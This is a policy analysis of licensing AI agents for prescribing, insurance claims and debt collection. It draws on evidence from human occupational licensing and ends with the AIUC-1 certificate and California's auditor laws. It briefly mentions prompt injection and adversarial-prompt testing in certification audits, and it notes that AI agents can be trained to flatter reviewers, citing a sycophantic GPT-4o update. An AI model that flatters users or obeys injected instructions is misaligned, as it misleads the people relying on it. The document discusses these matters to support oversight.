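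A status list works only if other businesses check it. The ALEC draft prohibits anyone from "knowingly" helping a company practice without a license, and a public list would make it harder for a pharmacy or bank to claim ignorance. Chan and colleagues describe "agent channels", which are separate entrances to online services for agents. A company could close its channel while people continued to use the ordinary website. Some agents can use the ordinary website too, so closing the channel wouldn't stop them all.

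Withdrawing credentials also restricts some kinds of work much more than others. A prescribing agent needs a pharmacy, and a trading agent needs an exchange. A claims agent needs a bank to pay a claim, but it can deny one without anyone's cooperation. If the state withdrew the agent's credentials over wrongful denials, the agent could still deny claims and would lose only the ability to pay them. The state would then have to rely on its order to the insurer, and perhaps on a rule that denials by an unlicensed agent have no legal effect.

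### Customers left midway

Patients may be waiting for prescriptions when their agent loses its license, so the ALEC draft requires every company to have an approved "Wind-Down and Continuity Plan" for insolvency, revocation or leaving the market. The plan names a successor to hold the patients' data, such as a state repository or a health information exchange (an organization that shares medical records between providers). The company must transfer all patient data to the successor within 72 hours, in a format that other systems can read, and must set aside enough money for the technical costs. If the company doesn't carry out the plan, the director can seize its surety bond and use the money to carry it out.

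The 72-hour rule protects records better than it protects patients. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner on the second day needs a prescriber, which a data repository can't provide. The plan should also name a clinic or telehealth service that has agreed to take urgent cases. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit. At that price, the minimum $50,000 bond would pay for about 1,280 visits, though injured patients might have claims on the same money.

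The events that trigger the plan also don't include suspension, although an emergency suspension gives patients the least warning. The company might not have to transfer anything while it waited for a hearing. A state could require it to hand over urgent cases on the first day of any suspension, and the rest of the records if the suspension lasted more than, say, a week.

For an insurer, the easiest solution is to make the agent pass its open claims to human adjusters. The regulator should also order the insurer to review the agent's earlier decisions. Chan and colleagues call for "rollbacks", which are ways to undo what an agent has done. Rollbacks would work for 400 wrongly denied claims, which an insurer can reopen, but not for a stroke that followed a bad prescription. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, so the company responsible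 for a mistake should pay to undo it.

### When the fault is in a shared model

Suppose a state has licensed 300 prescribing agents from different companies, all built on the same model. Each handles 1,000 prescription renewals a month, so together they handle about 10,000 a day. A new version of the model often overlooks kidney disease when a patient mentions it in passing, which causes a serious error in one renewal out of 500, or about 20 a day.

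If the regulator suspended only the license of the company where someone first noticed the fault, it would prevent one error every 15 days and leave the other 299 agents running. Suspending all 300 would prevent every error but send 10,000 patients a day to human clinicians. At five minutes per patient, the state would need about 104 extra clinicians working eight hours a day.

The state would also have to hold a prompt hearing for every company that wanted one. Even at one a day, 300 hearings would take more than a year of working days. The state could instead hold one joint hearing on whether the new version was faulty, and presume that every agent using it had the fault. A company could rebut the presumption by showing that its own agent handled a set of kidney cases correctly, for example because separate software checked for the disease.

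A better order would apply to the model version and leave the licenses in place. Every company would have a day to stop using that version for renewals, and could then return to an earlier approved version or send patients to clinicians. Only a company that ignored the order would risk its license. The order would work much better if the license required each company to keep a tested fallback ready, and if the developer still offered the older version.

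Under the ALEC draft, an order against a model version might count as a general restriction, which would need six of the advisory board's nine votes, whereas suspending a single license needs no vote. The director could therefore find it legally easier to suspend 300 licenses separately than to issue one order against the version.

The director might not even know which companies to contact, because the draft lets version records leave out the underlying model. The state should require every license file to name the model and its current version. Even then, the state couldn't threaten to revoke the developer's license, because the developer wouldn't have one.

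### The same agent under a new name

After the state revokes a company's license, the founder could set up another company, rename the agent, reword the prompt and apply again. The new prompt's hash wouldn't match the old one, and the new company would have a clean record.

Trucking regulators have dealt for years with "chameleon carriers", companies that reopen under a new identity to escape their safety records. Under a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration rule (FMCSA, 2012), the agency can merge a relaunched company's records with its predecessor's. The company gets an administrative review before an order to stop operating takes effect. According to the law firm Benesch (2026), Congress strengthened the ban on such relaunches a few weeks after the 2012 rule to cover companies that use common ownership, management or control to evade regulations.

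Transport Topics' *Perspective* lists the signs of a relaunch that investigators look for, including shared owners, trucks, drivers and addresses, and a new registration number issued immediately after the old company had to stop. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that federal officials told the owner of Jaypur Logistics on May 11 that he couldn't operate through an affiliated company, and he reopened one on May 13. Other relaunches are harder to catch. Truckers News' *Guest Opinion* says the agency has issued more than 100,000 new numbers in some years and often detects a relaunch only after the trucks are back on the road.

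To check whether a new agent is one that lost its license, a regulator could look for the same owners, similar prompts and the same tools. It could also run the new agent on the old one's test cases. If both made the same unusual mistakes, that would be a reason to investigate. But unrelated agents can share mistakes if they use the same model, so similar mistakes should count only alongside evidence about the owners or the prompt.

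How much a relaunch matters depends on why the agent lost its license. If the agent was inaccurate, the new version has to pass the same exam, and passing may mean that the company has fixed the problem. If the company used the agent to secretly steer patients to its own pharmacy, the new version could easily pass an ordinary exam and then start steering patients again.

#### Brokers who moved to insurance

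A company can also avoid discipline by moving to a more lenient regulator. In *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) studied what happened when FINRA tried to push out brokers with bad records. They combined the records of brokers, investment advisers and insurance producers, and found that more than 40 percent of these people were registered with more than one regulator.

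In 2018, FINRA proposed a rule that would make a firm consult FINRA, and possibly get its approval, before hiring a high-risk broker. A broker was high-risk if they had a final criminal matter or at least two listed events in the past five years, such as settlements or fines of $15,000 or more. A second rule, proposed in 2019, would let FINRA require firms with many high-risk brokers to set aside money for customers' claims. FINRA adopted both rules in 2021, but firms had begun dismissing high-risk brokers while the rules were still proposals.

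The researchers identified 4,062 high-risk brokers in 2018 and compared them with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. After 2018, the annual rate of leaving FINRA's regime rose by about 2.4 percentage points more among high-risk brokers who also had insurance licenses than among other brokers. The effect was largest in 2019, when their departure rate was nearly 7.5 points above that of dually licensed colleagues whom the rules didn't target. High-risk brokers without insurance licenses were no more likely to leave than before, so the rules mainly moved people who were already licensed to sell insurance.

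Of the high-risk brokers who left FINRA's regime after 2018, 98 percent were registered to sell insurance. More than 90 percent of those could sell annuities, retirement products that can closely resemble investments. Almost 15 percent of the departing brokers later returned.

Two of the paper's claims look too strong. Its abstract says the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave, but even if the 7.5-point effect applied to all 4,062, it would account for only about 300 departures in 2019. Honigsberg and colleagues also report that none of the high-risk brokers who left FINRA's regime left financial services, although some would normally have retired. Among everyone who left FINRA's regime between 2012 and 2022 and stayed out, only about 26.5 percent were registered with another financial regulator. From its description, the paper's main sample appears to include only people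 still registered somewhere in 2022, which would raise the 98 percent figure. The move to insurance is real, but the true share could be lower.

The brokers appear to have continued their misconduct after moving to insurance. In Texas, the one state with usable data, insurance producers with a record of misconduct were more than twelve times as likely as average to commit misconduct. Former brokers with clean records did better than other producers. FINRA barred one broker in 2008 after alleging that he had sent clients false account statements, but he still held five types of Florida insurance license in 2022.

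An AI company could make a similar move with few changes to its software. The ALEC draft requires a license for an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication by itself, but not for one that only advises on a chronic, non-critical condition. A company that lost its license could relabel the agent as an adviser and let it suggest the same doses to the same patients. A revocation order should therefore cover the company's unlicensed health products too, at least until the state has reviewed them.

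#### Rehiring after misconduct

Brokers can often stay in the same industry as well. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million financial advisers registered in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of that group found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

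The firms that hired these advisers tended to already employ more people with bad records and were less likely to fire them for new offenses. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that about 75 percent of advisers who committed misconduct were still working in the industry a year later. The records are public, but Matvos and Seru argue that less sophisticated customers don't know they exist or how to interpret them.

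Agents could change employers even more easily. If one insurer dropped a claims agent for denying too many claims, the vendor could sell it to another the same day, and an insurer that wanted to pay out less might see the denials as an advantage. Operators therefore can't be relied on to avoid agents with bad records.

### Which remedies would carry over

Banning a company's owners keeps them from returning under a new name or with a new employer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2018 that its cases had permanently banned 177 individuals and corporations from debt collection. According to Military Consumer, courts impose these bans at the FTC's request, and the FTC publishes a list of those banned.

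Banning owners would work well for a small AI company, whose founder is likely to be behind any relaunch. It makes less sense for a large insurer with thousands of shareholders, where the state could instead bar the executive who hid the fault. The ALEC draft's criminal background checks might miss an owner who had lost a license, since losing one usually isn't a crime. The checks also cover only people who own at least 10 percent of the company, so eleven equal partners would avoid them. The state should ask applicants whether anyone who owns or controls the company has ever run an agent that lost its license.

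Another way around a ban is to buy a company with a clean record. The trucking agency has warned that it will deactivate registration numbers that companies improperly sell or transfer, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens Enforcement of Carrier Number Transfers*. A license for an AI agent should likewise require new approval when control of the company changes.

Shared records would help regulators enforce bans across state lines, but such records can be poor. When Honigsberg and colleagues asked state insurance regulators for data on misconduct, most declined, often because the information was confidential or nobody tracked it. Gaps like these could be a serious problem under the ALEC draft, which generally requires a state to license a company that already has an unrestricted license for a similar service in another state. The founder of a banned company could start a new one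 in a lenient state, get a license there and return to the first state without repeating the trial period. The first state could refuse if the new company itself faced discipline or the other state's rules were materially weaker, but perhaps neither would be true.

A useful national record would list each agent's operator, vendor, controlling owners and model version, the reason for any discipline, and what the company repaired. Repairs belong in the record because a company can completely remove a bad instruction from an agent's prompt, whereas a human adviser who has cheated clients may do it again at the next firm. If the record showed only the revocation, other states might reject an agent that had become safe, and companies would have another reason to relaunch agents under new names.

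A state could easily adapt FINRA's reserve requirement by demanding a larger bond from any operator whose owners or vendor had a record of serious violations. A decent company could still try again, and some money would be available if it failed.

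## Judging whether licensing improves conduct: evidence from human occupations

Testing agents, checking their versions and holding hearings would cost states and companies a lot of money, which is worthwhile only if licensing leads to better treatment of customers. Licensing laws cover nearly 30 percent of American workers, according to NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*, so economists have had many chances to study their effects. They have found one striking benefit, many cases of higher prices, and several occupations in which stricter rules didn't measurably improve the service.

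### Why licensing might help or hurt

*Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter* (Kleiner and Todd, 2009) describes the simplest theory of licensing, in which a state keeps incompetent and dishonest people out of an occupation and punishes those who later do bad work. The theory assumes that the officials who do this are capable and unbiased and cost almost nothing.

Even with such officials, losing a license may not be much of a threat. A mortgage broker whose main skill is selling could lose the license and sell cars for similar pay. The state may need to add fines, stop expelled brokers from returning, or make every broker put up money that they would forfeit for misconduct. It could also let fewer people in, so that license holders earn more than they could elsewhere and have more to lose. Higher earnings would also reward people for training. On this view, high prices for licensed work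 help improve its quality.

The economist Milton Friedman thought the real purpose of licensing was to raise prices. He argued in 1962 that members of an occupation almost always end up running its licensing system and use it to keep out competitors and protect colleagues from complaints, so customers pay more for worse service. He also argued that a fair measure of quality has to include the service received by people who can't afford a licensed provider and turn to something cheaper and worse.

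Later theories start from the idea that customers often can't tell good providers from bad ones before paying. If a state requires an expensive course, some low-quality providers leave, and average quality and price both rise. This helps customers who care most about quality and hurts those who would have been content with a cheap, mediocre service, which now costs more or has disappeared.

For AI agents, licensing's effect on supply depends on what the law allows now. A license like the one in the ALEC draft would let more companies offer prescribing, while requiring a license for the claims agents that insurers already use would probably mean fewer of them. Friedman's worry about restricted entry therefore applies more to claims agents than to prescribing agents, at least at first. Once a few medical companies had licenses, they might lobby for tests that new competitors couldn't afford.

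### Midwives

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwives in the early 20th century. Most women gave birth at home with one doctor or one midwife, so a mother's death reflected that person's work more directly than it would in a modern hospital with many specialists. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) uses state death records from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states required midwives to have a license. The study has figures from before and after the law for 18 of those states.

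The researchers compared changes in maternal deaths between states that adopted a midwife licensing law and states that didn't, adjusting for factors such as the number of physicians and the quality of water and milk. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 percent, or roughly 45 deaths per 100,000 births from an average of 648. If midwives attended about 40 percent of births, deaths among their patients fell by about 18 percent.

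Two checks make the result more convincing. Maternal deaths were not already falling faster in these states just before they passed their laws. Deaths from tetanus, and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, didn't fall after the laws passed. They probably would have if better general hygiene had been responsible.

The laws varied widely in strictness. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. California required them to have a diploma from a midwifery school and pass a state exam. Even the lightest rules, which required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, reduced deaths by about 5 percent. Laws that required an exam but no diploma had about the same effect. Laws that required a diploma reduced deaths by nearly 13 percent, although the differences between the three groups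 could be due to chance.

Enforcement may have mattered more than the exam. In towns and cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly, deaths fell by almost 9 percent. In the countryside the estimated drop was less than 4 percent, and the true effect could have been zero.

Many of the laws also limited what midwives could do. Several states barred them from using forceps or giving drugs, and New Jersey and Washington required them to summon a physician if labor became abnormal. Deaths from other complications fell as well as deaths from infection, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that licensed midwives recognized trouble and called for help in time. An agent's license could similarly list the cases that the agent must hand to a person.

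But states were regulating midwives for the first time, and some midwives had no formal training. Introducing basic rules may do far more good than tightening existing ones. Licensing would be new for AI agents too, but an insurer's claims agent already works for a licensed company, and a medical model has probably been trained on more textbooks than those midwives had read.

Studies of health workers who already needed licenses have mostly found smaller benefits or none. According to research that Anderson and colleagues cite, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest licensing for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits. Kleiner and Todd report that dentists' hourly pay was about 15 percent higher in strict states. Another study in the same review found no evidence that requiring physicians to supervise nurse midwives affected babies' birth weight or injuries during birth,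 but it did find that supervision made cesarean sections more likely. The evidence on child care is more encouraging, with state rules associated with better service, though also with fewer centers.

Kiser studied a modern license that increased the supply of midwives. Using birth records from 1989 to 2021, she found that home births rose by 20 to 30 percent when states began licensing midwives who aren't nurses, and she found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. The medical AI bills are closer to this case, since they would also use a license to let new providers in. However, the increase was largest among mothers with low-risk pregnancies, so the result doesn't show that the new midwives could have safely handled difficult births. A state that let AI agents prescribe might similarly see good results at first because most of the patients who signed up were healthy.

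### Home repairs and the cost across occupations

Customers who hire a plumber or an electrician online can see both whether the person has a license and what earlier customers thought. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how much customers care about each. It uses data from a large American home improvement website, covering more than a million requests for work in 2015, according to JLC's *Research*. Verified licenses appeared on different professionals' profiles at different times, which made it possible to estimate how much a license's appearance changed customers' choices.

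Farronato and colleagues found that licensing status mattered little to customers compared with prices and reviews. They also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the site again.

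A customer may leave a good review without knowing that the work was bad. A homeowner can tell whether an electrician arrived on time, but may not discover bad wiring until it causes a fire. So the study is strong evidence that licensing doesn't make customers happier, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make them safer. Reviews of AI agents can be even less reliable, because a company can train an agent to please its reviewers. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, relied partly on thumbs-up ratings from users. A patient might give five stars to an agent that renewed a dangerous prescription without asking awkward questions.

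Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. They estimated that it reduced the total value workers and customers get from an occupation by an average of 12 percent, with workers bearing 70 percent of the loss and customers 30 percent.

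Customers valued licensed work more, but not by enough to cover the higher price. If a license requirement added $100 to the price of a job, customers would on average consider the work worth about $80 more, leaving them about $20 worse off. Workers lost more because qualifying takes time and money. Higher wages made up for about $6,000 of every $10,000 that qualifying cost them.

The result is an average, so some of these licenses may still be worthwhile. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Negative Value of a Job License* points out that it also reveals little about occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. The result is more relevant to independent adjusters, since about 18 states don't license them. What customers are willing to pay can't reflect harms they never notice, such as an adjuster wrongly telling them that their policy doesn't cover a leak.

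The costs of licensing would also be spread differently for AI. Every human applicant has to qualify separately, whereas one test can cover every copy of an agent. Suppose a company pays physicians $117,000 a year to review 3,000 of its agent's decisions. If the agent renews 1.2 million prescriptions a year, the review adds about 10 cents to the cost of each renewal. A small clinic whose agent handles 5,000 renewals a year would pay more than $23 per renewal for the same review. Licensing would therefore cost society less per decision than it does with people, but it could increase large companies' advantage over small ones.

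### Mortgage brokers

Mortgage brokers help borrowers find loans, and they usually earn their fee when the loan closes, whether or not the borrower can repay it. An AI sales agent would have a similar conflict of interest. Brokers arranged most American home loans in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and states had very different rules for them. Several groups of economists have used those differences to study which rules worked.

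Kleiner and Todd studied 24 kinds of state requirements for brokers from 1996 to 2006, including education, exams, experience and branch offices. Their overall measures of strictness had no significant relationship with how the market performed. Only the requirement that a broker post a surety bond or have a minimum net worth stood out.

The average bond that states required of mortgage brokers was about $27,000 in 2005. Doubling the requirement was associated with 8 to 10 percent fewer brokers and other lending staff relative to the population, and about 9 percent fewer new subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit. Kleiner and Todd's estimates imply that it was also associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the share of subprime loans in foreclosure, whereas foreclosures should have fallen if the bonds had kept out bad brokers.

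The researchers tested whether states had raised their bonds because they already had many foreclosures. Earlier foreclosures didn't predict which states adopted a bond or net worth rule, but the test covered only 17 states. The researchers don't fully explain the result. In slides for the Federal Trade Commission, Kleiner (2008) concluded that broker licensing "does not look like a silver bullet".

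Later studies using individual loan records are more favorable to licensing. *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Licensing On Loan Origination Standards and Defaults* (Shi, 2012) compared a state at the 75th percentile of strictness with one at the 25th. The rate of serious delinquency (payments at least 90 days late) was lower in the stricter state, by almost 20 percent of the average rate. *The effect of mortgage broker licensing under the originate-to-distribute model* (Shi and Zhang, 2018) found that defaults rose less in states that had tightened their rules, especially among borrowers with low credit scores.

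Friedman's point about substitutes could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose higher bonds made licensed brokers more careful but pushed some borrowers to worse lenders. The brokers' loans would improve while foreclosures increased statewide. The studies also used different loans and methods, so this is only one possibility. Still, a state that licenses medical agents should measure outcomes for all patients, including those who don't use the agents. If a strict license made the agents expensive, some patients would ask an ordinary chatbot about their blood thinners instead, and any resulting strokes wouldn't appear in licensees' records.

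#### Individuals and companies

Agarwal, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *Mortgage Brokers and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Oversights*, studied whether bonds affect companies the same way they affect individuals. This matters for AI because a company would usually post the bond. The study covered 449,084 loans that New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, made through 33,294 brokers between 1997 and 2006. About 45,000 came from brokers who were sole owners of their businesses, and the rest came through companies and partnerships.

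When states raised the bond and net worth requirements, the sole owners' loans defaulted less often, but the companies' loans did not. The requirement was the same for both, but a sole owner bears all of it, while ten partners sharing a $50,000 obligation are responsible for $5,000 each. The partners' business is also probably larger to begin with.

The companies responded by choosing borrowers with higher credit scores and larger down payments, which investors could see. But the loans became riskier according to New Century's internal ratings, which investors couldn't see. The sole owners looked more closely at details such as how long borrowers had held their jobs and whether they could document their income. A regulator of AI agents should expect operators to behave like the companies and improve whatever the regulator measures, perhaps letting everything else get worse. For example, if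 the license limited only wrongful denials, an agent might approve every claim but offer too little.

Other licensing rules, including experience and continuing education requirements, were associated with fewer defaults on the companies' loans. This suggests that a state could get more from checking the people who run an AI service than from requiring a small bond from the company.

Sole owners improved, but they also charged higher interest and lent less, and the researchers think that some people who would have repaid a loan couldn't get one. The drop in defaults appeared a year after a state raised its requirement, faded in the second year, returned in the third and was gone by the fourth. All the loans came from one lender, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

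### Debt collectors and insurance adjusters

Complaints about debt collectors are very common. *Defining Larger Participants of the Consumer Debt Collection Market* (2025), a comment by the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, reports that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had received 864,422 complaints by September 2025. In an earlier CFPB survey, 53 percent of people contacted by collectors said there was a problem with the debt.

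The two groups objected to a CFPB plan to supervise fewer debt collectors, arguing that licensing collectors "is not a substitute for robust supervision". Supervision lets examiners look through a company's records before anyone complains and give it a confidential list of things to fix. The groups say few if any states have the resources to check whether collectors follow federal law. About 200 to 250 collectors were large enough for the CFPB to examine, and the largest cut under discussion would have left between 11 and 64.

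These are consumer advocacy groups, and their comment doesn't compare states that license collectors with states that don't. But their argument fits what happened with midwives, where the laws had the most effect in the places that enforced them. Minnesota, for example, would probably learn of a registered collector's threatening phone call only if someone complained.

The complaints also suggest that an exam for collectors would miss many problems. In almost 40 percent of them, the main problem was an attempt to collect money that the person said they didn't owe. A polite collector who knows the law can still pursue the wrong person if the creditor's records are wrong. An AI agent with the same records would make the same mistake, and it could call thousands of people a day. The state would need to check the records as well as the agent.

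Examiners may soon have to do this often. The comment cites a 2024 survey in which a quarter of debt collection firms used AI or machine learning. Of those using or considering it, 56 percent named self-service or virtual negotiation as a use. Meanwhile, private lawsuits under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act had fallen by more than half since 2014, partly because Supreme Court decisions made it harder to sue in federal court. A state therefore can't count on debtors' lawyers to catch a bad agent.

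Complaints per resident can't show whether licensing debt collectors works. Georgia had 5.8 complaints per 1,000 residents and Alabama had 3.0, but Georgians may have more debts in collection. A better comparison would measure complaints per 1,000 debts in collection before and after a state introduced a license.

Adjusters would be easier to study, because some states license independent adjusters and others don't. Kleiner and Todd compared mortgages within metropolitan areas that cross state borders, where the local economy is similar but the rules differ. A researcher could similarly compare how often one insurer's home insurance customers on each side of a border successfully appealed a denial. If licensed human adjusters made no fewer wrongful denials than unlicensed ones, a state would have less reason to copy their license for AI agents.

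### Boards made up of the profession

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, watched state licensing boards at work for her book *The Licensing Racket*. In the Marketplace interview *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she explained that these boards consist mostly of members of the profession they regulate. She thinks board members understand their own work very well but not how their rules affect everyone else, such as by slowing the adoption of new technology.

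One of her examples is Tennessee's board for alarm installers. A programmer was selling schools and hospitals software that recognized the faces of people who shouldn't be on the premises. The board decided that this was close enough to installing an alarm system to require a license. Getting one would have taken months, and his competitors caught up in the meantime. The board also pursued someone who had put up a neighbor's doorbell camera.

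Both cases concern outsiders, so they can't show whether the board was too lenient with its own licensees. Friedman predicted that boards would be lenient because their members have more to gain from punishing competitors than colleagues. That doesn't always happen. FINRA, though a private organization, pushed firms to drop brokers with bad records, while some state insurance regulators didn't even track misconduct.

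The main defense of professional boards is that outsiders often can't judge the work. A board of software engineers might have missed the problem, raised by the chair of Utah's medical board, of illnesses that patients don't mention to Doctronic's agent. Self-interest doesn't necessarily make a rule bad, either. Doctors led the campaign against midwives, their competitors, and studies from the time suggest that trained midwives' patients died less often than doctors' patients did. Yet the licensing laws that resulted saved mothers' lives.

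A licensing board for AI agents could be too strict or too lenient, depending on who sat on it. Physicians and adjusters might set standards that no agent could meet, including some they couldn't meet themselves, while experts from AI companies might set standards that every existing agent already met. Taking equal numbers from each group wouldn't be enough, because they might trade favors. It would be better for both groups to advise on the tests and for officials with no financial interest in the result to make the decisions. The board should also publish how human professionals score on the same cases, so that anyone could see whether a pass mark was unreasonable.

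Professional boards will also have trouble deciding whom to pursue. Allensworth gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT to write a contract. If an unlicensed person had written it, the bar could order them to stop. With ChatGPT, the bar would have to choose between OpenAI and the person who typed the request. A license that names an operator would settle this for agents that do regulated work, but not for a general chatbot that answers a legal question in passing.

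### Which mechanisms would carry over to an agent

Licensing can improve human work in at least five ways. The table gives a judgment about each, based on the research above and on how agents differ from people.

| Mechanism | Would it work on the agent? | Would it work on the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out bad applicants | Yes, probably better than with people | Yes |
| Training | Only through the developer | Yes, for the people who configure and supervise the agent |
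| Fear of losing a livelihood | No | Yes for a startup, weakly for a large company |
| Information for buyers | Only if the buyer chooses the agent | Only if the buyer chooses the operator |
| A bond that pays victims | No | Yes, if it is large enough |

The case for screening is the strongest, because one bad agent can handle as much work as thousands of bad employees. Suppose six prescribing agents each handle 10,000 renewals a month. Five of them make one serious error in 2,000 renewals, and the sixth makes one in 200. Together they make 75 serious errors a month, 50 of them by the sixth agent. If a licensing test excluded the sixth agent and the other five took over its patients, there would be 30 errors a month, a reduction of 60 percent. The benefit would be much smaller if hospitals could already recognize the bad agent and avoid it.

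A state should also screen the operator, because the agent's test results won't show whether its owner has a record of cheating customers. The state would still need those tests to find out whether the agent overlooks kidney disease, which a background check on the owner can't show.

**Training** taught midwives to keep their hands clean, and investment advisers who had passed an exam with more ethics questions committed less misconduct. An agent learns nothing from taking an exam, but its developer may train it to do well, and any improvement would reach every copy. The operator's staff can learn from training as other people do. For example, a claims manager who has studied the rules on evidence is less likely to write a prompt telling the agent to reject every claim without photographs. Agarwal and colleagues' results for mortgage companies give some support to requiring staff training.

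**Fear of losing a livelihood** can't deter an agent, which has no livelihood. It deters an operator only if the license is worth more than the misconduct. Suppose a claims agent saves an insurer $20 on each of 1,000 claims a month, so losing its license would cost the insurer $240,000 a year. If a harsher prompt led the agent to wrongly deny 40 more claims a month at $5,000 each, the insurer would keep an extra $2.4 million a year. An insurer that cared only about money would take the risk. To deter it, the state would have to make it repay the customers and also fine it. An officer with a personal license at stake would be easier to deter, because the officer would gain little from the extra denials.

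**Information for buyers** seems to be the weakest of the five. Customers on the home improvement website paid little attention to licenses, even though they were choosing whom to let into their homes. Policyholders don't choose their insurer's claims agent, and debtors don't choose their collector, so seeing a license number would do almost nothing for either group. A hospital does choose its agent, but it would probably learn more from the agent's error rates on different kinds of patients than from whether the agent had a license.

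A bond can't work on an agent that owns nothing, and it works less well on an operator than it may seem to. Kleiner and Todd explain that when a mortgage broker is bonded, the surety company pays the victims and then tries to recover the full amount from the broker, so the bond doesn't insure the broker. The premium depends on how likely claims are and whether the surety could get its money back. On a $100,000 bond, a low-risk broker might pay $1,000 to $2,000 a year and a high-risk one $10,000 to $15,000.

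For a small operator, the surety could be a second examiner, asking to see test results before agreeing to a low premium. Research that Kleiner and Todd cite offers some encouraging evidence from real estate, where states that required brokers to have bonds had fewer complaints about them. A rich insurer with a careless agent would probably still get a low premium, because the surety could be confident of recovering its money.

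The bond's size also has to reflect how much harm an agent can do. Minnesota's collection agencies never have to post more than $100,000, which would cover 20 wrongly denied claims of $5,000 each. An agent that wrongly denied 60 such claims a month would use up the bond in about ten days. A state that wants the bond to protect customers and make the operator careful should let the amount rise with the number of decisions the agent makes, without a low maximum.

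## Choosing between a license, voluntary certification and registration

A state worried about bad AI agents could license them, let a private body certify the good ones, or keep a register of who runs each agent. The three approaches differ greatly in cost and in what happens to an agent that has no license, certificate or registration.

| | License | Voluntary certification | Compulsory registration |
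|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | Work by agents that fail the state's test | Purchases of bad agents by buyers who look for the certificate | Agents that nobody can trace, and banned owners who return under their own names |
| Main cost | State staff, delay and fewer competitors | Audit fees, which the vendor usually pays | A form and a small fee |
| An agent without it | Can't lawfully do the work | May lose customers or insurance | Can't lawfully do the work until its operator fills in the form |

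Voluntary certification depends on buyers choosing certified agents, but policyholders don't choose their insurer's claims agent. A certificate can protect policyholders only if the insurer cares about the same faults they do.

### A private certificate for AI agents

In 2025 a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard it uses to certify AI agents. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

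Certification takes most companies about four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The company chooses which agents to submit, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC collects the company's policies, technical documents and testing procedures, identifies gaps and helps the company fix them. Technical tests and a final audit follow. Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to conduct these audits, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts.

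The tests check for invented facts, unsafe use of tools, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. The controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also include outside tests, at least every three months, for harmful answers, such as high-risk advice or deception, and for answers beyond the agent's intended scope. There is a full audit every year. An agent that changed every month would still go through about three versions between quarterly tests.

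PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has passed. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, has also passed. Its platform runs more than three million agents for customer support, sales and other work, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Customers presumably give many of these agents their own prompts and tools, and nobody can have audited them all. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and leaves the definition to the vendor, so Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered.

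AIUC also offers liability insurance to AI vendors and their customers, according to Insurance Journal. Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". ElevenLabs says its certificate let "leading insurers" underwrite AI-specific coverage for the first time.

The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave many inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That is reasonable to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. If outside insurers bear most of them, as ElevenLabs' description suggests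 they might, AIUC has less reason to be strict.

For regulated work, the bigger problem is that the certificate mainly protects the agent's buyer. An insurer buying a claims agent wants to know that it won't leak customers' data or pay fraudsters, and AIUC-1 is useful for that. But wrongful denials save the insurer money, so it has little reason to pay for a test of them unless a regulator or court makes such denials expensive.

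### California's audit laws

California decided to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The laws cover audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client while auditing that client, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules. The public can report misconduct through the registry.

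The second creates a higher status, the "independent verification organization", for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria and the procedures for suspending an organization. This status works like a certificate because other registered auditors may still conduct audits. The registry is compulsory, like Minnesota's list of debt collectors.

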